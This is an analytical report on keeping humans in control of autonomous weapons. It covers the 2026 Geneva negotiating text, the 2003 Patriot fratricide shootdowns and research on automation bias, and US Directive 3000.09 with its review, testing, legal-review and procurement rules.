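According to Human Rights Watch, the main losses in the final text are the references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also narrows the applicable law from international law in general to humanitarian law.

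The four technical terms are not in the December rolling text. They entered the drafts in 2026, and the ICRC linked them to paragraph 32 because users cannot anticipate a weapon's effects if they do not know how it behaves. Stop Killer Robots likewise argued that an adequate understanding of the effects depends on these four qualities. In the example, the army cannot work out the risk of either mission without knowing the error rate of 0.2%.

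The objections to the terms concerned their precision. Britain said they are widely used technical terms without a distinct legal meaning, according to a transcript of the debate on testing (United Nations, 2026). "Traceable" usually means that the data and logic behind a system's output can be reconstructed, rather than that the person responsible can be found. Australia and Singapore supported adding "adequately" or a similar word, as France had suggested, while Ukraine thought the requirement was common sense. Adding "adequately" would have been better than deleting the terms, since no weapon is perfectly predictable and no state was asking for perfect predictability. The chair's later summary keeps only a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood".

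Removing design and development from the text matters because most of the measures depend on equipment. A crew cannot set a timer, a cap on attacks or a recall link that the manufacturer did not install. The December text would have obliged states to take all the rules into account while designing and developing the weapon. Paragraph 37 still includes legal reviews, in which a state could reject a munition without a timer, but Türkiye recorded that each state would conduct them according to its own obligations. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the main duty to review new weapons.

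Removing the reference to ethics probably changes less in practice, because "due regard" for ethical considerations is almost impossible to check. Paragraph 30 of the 1 September draft also referred to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, older wording that campaigners already rely on.

Human Rights Watch somewhat overstated how far the group narrowed the applicable law, if the chair's description of the adopted requirement is exact. The chair said the requirement was to comply with "international law applicable in armed conflict". The United States had proposed that phrase, and Norway thought it would include human rights law as far as that applies in war.

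Other states joined Russia and the United States in pressing for cuts during the debate on 1 September. Israel asked the chair to delete the general reference to international law and the assessment of legal and ethical considerations. Canada and Britain supported the American phrase on applicable law. Switzerland and South Korea had also spoken in its favour, but Switzerland complained that the group had reduced the practical measures "perhaps already too much". The group made its last cuts in informal meetings, so it is hard to say who was behind each one.

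### Whether people can exercise all the control before launch

The chair's draft of 1 September allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the weapon's use will be lawful. Norway objected that this made a decision before activation sufficient. It accepted that such a decision would sometimes be enough, but argued that Additional Protocol I requires constant care to spare civilians, and therefore a new assessment when circumstances change. Pakistan objected that a commander could comply by judging in good faith that the attack would be lawful, regardless of anyone's ability to constrain the weapon afterwards.

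Israel disliked the same words for the opposite reason. It thought they might require a human decision about each specific use, even though people could exercise judgement through earlier measures.

Ireland proposed that people must "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore took this to mean constant control and gave the example of an air-defence system, where no human could usefully intervene when missiles arrive within seconds. Finland added that with every weapon there is a point after which no person can abort the attack, though an autonomous weapon's own software might still call it off. Norway answered that the Irish wording did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply the result of a judgement at the point where the law requires one.

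Norway's reading is sensible, and it deals with Singapore's example. The law does not require anyone to reassess an attack on a missile in the three seconds before impact, because nobody can, but it does require a reassessment when a convoy appears two hours into a four-hour search. Finland's point about software is less convincing, because the software that calls off the attack is the same software that mistook a truck for a launcher.

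The example suggests that control before launch can be enough when the limits are tight. In the half-hour mission, the crew's information is never more than half an hour old while the munitions are in the air, and the expected number of false matches is 0.03. In the four-hour mission, the crew rely on much older information, so they need either a recall link or a very good reason to believe that no traffic will arrive. A rule could allow longer missions only for weapons that someone can recall. Sri Lanka opposed the word "indirectly" altogether, calling it a loophole, although it accepted that armies face practical difficulties. If the rules did not allow indirect control, both missions would be unlawful, and so would most automatic missile defence.

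The United States proposed the measure on cancelling an engagement because it recognised the concern about long delays between a human judgement and its effects. The phrase "to the extent feasible" weakens the measure. An army that buys munitions without a radio can truthfully say that recalling them is not feasible. A rule on design could have required the army to explain why it had not bought munitions with a radio, but the group removed the references to design.

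The adopted text leaves the dispute open. According to the chair's summary, it specifies in some way how people exercise control and judgement, but Türkiye stated for the record before adoption that the text did not require constant direct control "at every phase" of use. Few delegations had asked for that. The more difficult question is whether an army may launch a weapon that will operate for hours and that it cannot call off.

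### Whether the rules add to existing law

Türkiye holds that the control wording creates no new legal standard, and it reads "must" as binding each state only to its existing obligations. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, and had proposed judgement and "care" in place of control. Pakistan had a good reply in September: "Care is a standard of conduct", whereas capacity is an ability to act. For example, a commander may take care and still have no way to stop the munitions.

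Australia likewise regards control and human judgement as a means of complying with the law, not as a separate obligation. The opposing states do not all claim that the requirement is new. The ICRC derives it from the existing duty to anticipate, direct and limit the effects of an attack, which is close to the Australian view. Belgium thought the group's contribution was to spell out how people exercise control over these weapons, and did not want the paragraphs merely to restate humanitarian law. Sri Lanka went further and argued that states had not designed the existing rules for algorithmic warfare and needed to add binding ones.

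The practical disagreement is about whether the measures are compulsory. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case. Israel wanted to introduce them with "can include, where appropriate", and Australia could not accept wording that required them in all circumstances. The chair's draft left open whether the measures were mandatory or optional, which Norway called "quite clever". Pakistan was willing to accept this if nobody made the measures explicitly optional.

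The American position was closer to the ICRC's than this argument implies. The United States thought that a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the effects and measures to limit civilian harm were always necessary. It applied the feasibility test mainly to deactivation and intervention. An army that launched the munitions without estimating how many trucks they might hit would therefore fail to meet either the American standard or the ICRC's.

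The two sides would disagree about an army that made the estimate, found that no civilians were nearby and launched the munitions with no time limit. If the munitions destroyed a launcher and harmed nobody, Türkiye and Australia could say that the army had complied with humanitarian law and that nothing more was required. Under the ICRC's approach, the army should have set a time limit anyway, because its information about the area would become less reliable with every hour.

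## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: what human supervision achieved

The loitering munitions example assumed that a crew who saw every match in time would stop 80% of mistaken attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American soldiers supervised Patriot air-defence batteries and could prevent a launch. The batteries still shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. Its software tracks and classifies objects in the sky. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought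 this mode unsuitable for the lower sky, where software can mistake many more things for a missile.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on 23 March. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew, who had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.

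The battery sent the object an automatic radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer with a code. The battery received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

They had few ways to check the classification. All coalition aircraft used a simple unencrypted code called Mode 1, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. An answer in Mode 4 would have prevented the attack. Loading the Mode 1 codes might not have helped, because a power failure might have disabled Mode 1 too.

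The crew could also have asked headquarters what else was flying nearby, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

The third option was to wait. The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting looked like the dangerous choice. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little attention to recognising false alarms.

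Other people had made the mistake more likely long before that minute. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The planners who set the return routes had not allowed for the batteries' positions. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but that nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

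US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official news story. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Hawley writes that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

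On 2 April, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare the launchers, but did not know, or forgot, that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher therefore fired. The Patriot missile searched for its target with its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit the F/A-18 instead.

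The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported a different version, given by Central Command. One battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery detected the "missile" and decided that it was itself the target. These reports made the operators "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

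The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley explains more, because Central Command's summary leaves out how the equipment and three groups of people could all mistake an aircraft for a much faster missile. Ding attributes the false track to several Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft. If so, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first battery's, because the same interference could have misled both.

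An Army board later decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight.

### Why the supervisors accepted the classification

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. The crews in 2003 made the first kind of error. The term suggests a weakness in the individual, but these soldiers were doing what the Army had taught them.

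The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, thought that largely automatic operation and trust in the software suited heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, by contrast, the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified just one sortie in 10,000, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would concern friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the software was 99.99% accurate would trust each alarm far too much.

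The crews had grounds for trusting Patriot against ballistic missiles. The Board judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But it said that the encrypted mode of IFF "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. An aircraft's failure to reply was therefore weak evidence that it was hostile.

The crews had also lost situational awareness, meaning they no longer understood what was happening around them well enough to notice when something was wrong. Hawley argues that automation causes this by turning operators into monitors. They have less to do from moment to moment, so they notice an abnormal event later and take longer to resume control. An American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

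Hawley had warned the Army about such problems in 1992, in a paper later published as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). The Army nevertheless went on to reduce its crews' training and experience.

Ding doubts that better operators would have made much difference, because they would still have had very little time and information to overrule the software. Ding puts more blame on the way the Army bought Patriot's software from the manufacturer, Raytheon, which delayed testing with users until it was too late to change the basic design. The doubt about better operators is more convincing for the Tornado, since an expert in the same seat would also have lacked the codes and the link to headquarters. Training could well have prevented the second shootdown, if Hawley's account is correct, because the tactical director needed only to know which mode the batteries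 were in. A clear display of the mode might have done the same.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries on a simplified version of the Patriot crews' task, telling friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more in which they had either 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after they answered, a supposed teammate suggested an answer and they could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether it was right.

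Participants changed their answer 23% of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge and 16% for those who knew most. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the chance by 1.7 percentage points, and a harder round raised it by 3.5. People who got every practice round wrong switched on an AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every one right.

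Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. Their results fit that explanation, but the effects are modest. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since about half of the advice was correct. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, and looked at the easier rounds, where a careful participant could work out the right answer.

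| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The estimates in the second row adjust for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and knowledge of AI. They still do not prove that military training made the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the civilians took the test in 2022, before most of them could have used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%, though the adjustment should account for some of that difference.

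The 45% in the last row is probably too high, which would exaggerate how much more often people reject good advice than accept bad advice. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have included it. The paper counts 1,592, roughly twice as many as there should be if it had included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The 45% therefore seems to include many people who gave the right answer, heard the AI agree and kept it.

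Rejecting a machine's correct identification can still be disastrous. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding gives more weight to the system's design. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a landing Navy aircraft, without alerting anyone. A sailor who asked about the old number would then have heard about a descending aircraft, which would have looked like an attack.

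Experiments on the general public may exaggerate automation bias among professionals. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The evidence was much weaker for experts doing tasks from their own work than for paid online workers judging matters in which they had no stake. This is a good reason not to apply the 18% to soldiers. But the Patriot crews were doing their own job and thought their lives depended on it, so a strong incentive to be right does not protect people who cannot check.

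### What training and design can change

The most effective designs make users think about a machine's output and verify it independently, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues cite. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A list of friendly aircraft due to land at that base would have been more useful to a Patriot crew than a sentence on the screen explaining why the object looked like a missile.

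Better software can also make supervision worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Armies could counter this by planting false alarms in exercises, so that operators get practice rejecting them.

Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications, but hardly lengthened the training. In later tests of software upgrades, crews still made the same kinds of mistake, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much the changes helped.

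Similar problems appeared on a US Navy ship in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The Navy's findings, quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, mention a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning people did not challenge a wrong decision firmly enough. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* also lists rushed training and failed equipment.

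### How far a system from 2003 is a guide

The Patriot cases do not show what share of mistaken attacks a supervising crew would stop. Investigators studied the launches that went wrong and did not publish a count of the false alarms that crews recognised and ignored.

In 2003, Patriot's software classified objects by flight profile and similar criteria that people had written, so investigators could see that the criteria were too broad and recommend narrower ones. It may be much harder to find out why image-recognition software confused a truck with a rocket launcher, even if such software makes fewer mistakes overall.

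The targets differ too. Working IFF would have saved the Tornado, but civilian trucks don't carry IFF. On the other hand, the crew of a loitering munition may have several minutes to look at a truck, and no reason to think it is about to kill them.

People also shoot down friendly aircraft without an automatic battery. In March 2026, the United States lost three F-15Es over Kuwait, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of shooting them down. A fair assessment of any supervised weapon compares its mistakes with those people would make on their own.

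### What a control clause would have to specify

A clause that simply required human control would probably not have saved either aircraft. Hawley writes that systems like Patriot had operated for about 20 years under an American requirement of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Developers and users accepted little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The Patriot units also had a chain of command and a limited set of targets, two of the measures that delegates discussed in September 2026.

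The British account implies that the first battery's crew themselves decided to fire at that particular object, so the agreed definition might not have covered the shootdown. A duty to check a machine's classification would therefore have to apply in semi-automatic mode too.

| Condition | What went wrong in 2003 | What a clause could require |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The Tornado's crew had no Mode 1 codes and a poor link to headquarters; similar radars seemed to confirm a false track | A working way to check a target that does not rely on the weapon's own classification |
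| Time | The Tornado's crew had about a minute and thought it dangerous to wait | Checks before the operation wherever there will be no time for them during it |
| Workload | Crews monitored for long quiet periods and then faced an emergency | Limits on shifts and on the number of weapons per operator, and drills with false alarms |
| Authority | The Army taught crews to fire early; a director misunderstood the effect of an order | A person who is free to refuse, and a firing command that nobody can give by accident |

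The requirement on information would have been the most likely to change the outcome. It would have barred the first battery from attacking supposed anti-radiation missiles until it had its codes and a proper link to headquarters. In the second case, the check would have had to come from a different kind of sensor, such as a radar aircraft, but the Defense Science Board found that the communication links for sharing tracks between such systems were "simply not there". The requirement would also have left batteries exposed to real missiles when they could not get a check.

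When a missile is a minute away, a crew has at most a minute to act, whatever a treaty requires. But a treaty clause can require armies to do more beforehand, such as narrowing the target criteria for each war, loading the codes and setting safe return corridors for aircraft, which the Board also recommended.

The evidence on workload is weaker. Neither inquiry summary reports that the crews were tired or had too many objects to watch, and Hawley is mostly concerned that they had too little to do. A limit on the number of weapons per operator makes more sense for someone watching twelve drones than for a Patriot crew.

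Authority is the hardest condition to write down, because the person best placed to refuse a shot may be too far away to decide in time. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took over the decision on every Patriot shot. Hawley notes that this effectively took the batteries out of the war, since a ballistic missile often arrives before a distant headquarters can answer. He would still let the system operate largely by itself in an attack by many missiles at once. The Air Force's rule led to no deaths in 2003, but only because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

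## United States Directive 3000.09: control through review and testing before use

The United States tries to secure human control of autonomous weapons mainly before they are used in war. Most of the steps that could have saved the two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003 also had to be taken before the war. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

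### From 2012 to the order of June 2026

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 after a revision led by Michael Horowitz, who also co-wrote the study of aircraft recognition. The text grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flow chart and a working group to advise the reviewers. But the experts Breaking Defense (2023) consulted found no major new limits. Horowitz said at the time that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

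In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, took the order to imply that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required it to review the text every year after that. There is no public sign that the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

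### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads the phrase as requiring people to decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not to control it manually. On that reading, an officer who sends munitions to search for rocket launchers exercises judgement by choosing where and when they search.

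In mid-2026, a Pentagon official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select their own targets. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the department's policy. The official may have meant only that a person always launches the weapon, but most people would hear a promise that a person approves each strike.

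The directive also sets more specific requirements. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. Its controls must give operators clear feedback on its status and show which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, a standard that might have prevented a Patriot battery from shooting down the F/A-18.

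### Which weapons skip the senior review

The directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. Four kinds of weapon fall under its general rules on design and testing but do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles
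- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

None of these exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that attacks people. The United States rejects the ICRC's proposed ban on such weapons, but its own policy requires senior officials to review each one unless somebody obtains a waiver.

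The exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, although the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do. Anduril, an American arms company, sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate group attacks. Its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack, so the military could class the drones as semi-autonomous even if their software could do more. Just Security reports that some weapons able to act alone are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone".

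The directive backs up its rule on intention, which would be weak alone, by requiring regional commanders to get senior approval before they use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. The airfield gun, for example, needs no senior review while it fires only at drones and an operator can stop it. Once the technician loads the profile that matches people, the gun loses its exemption, and the commander breaks the directive by using it without approval. On this point the Pentagon's policy is better than the American-led draft articles taken to Geneva, which left the status of the technician's change unclear.

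### One munition from proposal to fielding

If the US Army wanted the invented loitering munition that searches for rocket launchers, it would need senior approval before formal development, because the weapon is for attack and no exemption applies. Formal development starts after the preliminary design, so the Army could build early prototypes without that approval. It could not send them to war without senior approval, because the directive counts any weapon available for operational use as fielded, whatever the Army calls it.

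The first three reviewers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They must verify that the design allows for human judgement, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for the risk to anything that isn't a target. They also check the test plans and a preliminary legal review. A working group supports them and includes members from the general counsel's office and the testing office.

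For the review before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research, and the reviewers need results instead of plans. The Army must show that trained crews can understand the munition and switch it on and off, and that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways. The Army also needs a way to detect when changes in the surroundings or in how the weapon is used could cause failures. These requirements address the kind of fault that testers found in the Patriot system but nobody corrected.

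In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior reviews. On a plain reading, the waiver does not remove the separate duties to test the munition and have lawyers review it.

Outsiders would have trouble checking most of this. In 2023, the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Congress has since obtained more information through the annual defence acts.

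| Decision about the munition | Who makes it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it needs senior review | The Army, with advice from the working group if it asks | Internal document if the Army claims an exemption |
| Whether to develop and field it | Three senior officials at each stage | Yearly report to Congress on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, until 2029 |
| Whether it is lawful | Military lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel | The same yearly report must now cover legal reviews |
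| Whether to waive the senior reviews | The deputy secretary | Written notice to Congress within 30 days |
| Whether an update needs a new senior review | In the first instance, the Army | None that the directive expressly requires |

The act for 2025 requires the yearly report, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records the addition on legal reviews. The waiver notice is the most useful of these documents. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), it must be unclassified, describe the weapon, and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, though the Pentagon can add a classified annex. All of it goes to congressional committees. A foreign government, or the family of a driver killed by the munition,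 would see only what the committees or the Pentagon chose to release.

### Testing, and the office that oversees it

The directive requires realistic tests against an adaptive enemy and analysis of unexpected behaviour. It sets no maximum error rate, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives.

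Showing that an error is rare takes many tests. Suppose the Army wants to be 95% confident that the munition mistakes a civilian truck for a launcher in no more than 0.2% of scans, the rate in the earlier example. It would need about 1,500 independent scans without a single false match, because 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The scans would have to include different trucks, loads, angles and weather, since 1,500 scans of the same truck would prove little. They would also have to match conditions in the country where the Army later fights, which it may not know yet.

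The Pentagon has an independent testing office to check such work, but in May 2025 Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian positions cut from 126 to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes an audit of the effects by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of those removed had finished testing or been cancelled. The office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons. It also lost two divisions, one of which had dealt with emerging technologies.

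GAO found a greater risk of undetected faults, though it did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with one. But the directive relies on this office to set standards for realistic tests and to direct further testing after a weapon changes, so the cuts weaken the directive without changing its text. In a separate study, GAO found that the Pentagon's testing policies for its main ways of buying weapons largely left out practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly during development.

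*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 GAO report in which officials said that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included target-recognition systems. The directive requires AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, so if any of these projects produces an autonomous weapon, departing from the guidelines could also breach the directive.

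### Legal reviews and software that changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds the protocol's more than 170 parties, which include Britain, China, France and Russia. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are not parties. It is disputed whether customary law requires the same review of all states, but the United States conducts legal reviews under its own policy.

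The words "some or all circumstances" allow lawyers to approve a weapon like the loitering munition with limits on where commanders may send it. To set those limits, they need the test results, because the design alone does not show how often the software is wrong. Article 36 does not require a state to publish or share the review, so another government cannot tell a careful review from a cursory one.

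Reviewers traditionally examined a weapon that would stay the same for decades. The munition's supplier, however, might retrain its software every month on new pictures of launchers. A new version could recognise launchers better but double the rate of false matches on civilian trucks to 0.4%, raising the expected number of false matches in the four-hour mission from 2.4 to 4.8. Article 36 refers to a "new" weapon, but states have not agreed when an update makes an existing weapon new. Lawyers would have little time for other work if they had to review every minor change, such as a correction to a menu, but if they never reviewed updates, their approval would soon apply to software no longer in use.

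The American directive is clearer than the treaty about changes to weapons. It requires legal review of modifications as well as new weapons, and a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. Smaller changes still need appropriate testing to confirm that they have not weakened critical safety features.

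This division is sensible because it sends most updates to engineers and the important ones to senior officials. Its weakness is that the Army makes the first judgement about which updates are substantial. The Army has to document a claim that a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not expressly require it to document a decision that an update is minor. A better rule would send the munition back for review whenever tests showed that the rate of false matches had risen above the figure in the approval, even if the programmers had changed only a few lines of code.

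### Writing control into the contract

Armies can also set requirements for a weapon when they buy it. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) presented a report on military procurement and AI at the March 2026 talks. According to the summary on UNODA's website, procurement is when armies specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that a system works as promised. Many states are now changing their procurement rules to acquire AI faster, and SIPRI wants them to use the same changes to carry out their legal obligations.

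The specification for the loitering munition could require a timer that the crew can set but the software cannot extend, a boundary the munition cannot cross, and a recall link that keeps working under a stated level of jamming. The contract could make payment depend on staying within a maximum rate of false matches on civilian trucks, measured with pictures the supplier has never seen. It could also give the army the right to the test data and require the supplier to report every change to the software. Without the data, military lawyers would have to rely on the supplier's claims about the munition's accuracy.

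An advantage of a contract is that an army can enforce it by refusing to pay. But the army can enforce only the requirements it chose to include, and an army in a hurry may include fewer. When Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That is defensible when soldiers lack a weapon they need, but civilians may bear some of the acquisition risk of an autonomous weapon.

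### Whether a supplier may refuse

Companies can also set conditions on how the military uses their systems. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had safeguards in its arrangements with the Pentagon against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the Pentagon asked for contract changes to remove them. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. The Lieber Institute reports that the Pentagon insisted on access for any lawful use, and that a resulting agreement with OpenAI referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

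The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the armed forces depend, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, with exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz connect that provision with the Anthropic dispute in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*.

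The government has a strong case against a supplier's off switch. No army can rely on missile defences that a company might disable during a war, and elected governments have a better claim than company executives to decide how a country defends itself. The clause on modifications also helps with software updates, since it stops a supplier from changing the munition's software without telling the army.

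But a limit that both sides accept before signing differs from an off switch, because the army knows about it in advance and can buy from another supplier. A supplier may also know better than its customer what a model can do reliably. The department's principles, which the directive incorporates, require AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within those uses. A general-purpose model that nobody has tested for selecting targets would not meet that standard, even if the contract allowed that use.

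The phrase "any lawful use" also does not require the department to follow the directive, because skipping a senior review breaks department policy but does not by itself make an attack unlawful. A contract that incorporates the policy is stronger, although it may lose its force if it adopts every later revision. A supplier's refusal does not replace public rules, because it restrains only the army's dealings with that supplier. When the Congressional Research Service wrote about the dispute, Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability.

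### Rigour, secrecy and repeal

Defenders of the directive say it builds in control before anyone depends on the weapon. CSIS called the senior review "incredibly rigorous", and Horowitz told NOTUS that the 2023 text could adapt to new technology. The directive's requirements largely support this view. They cover design and call for technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, while the expert group in Geneva cut its references to design and explainability from the September 2026 text. The United States opposes a binding treaty, but a treaty could borrow much from its policy.

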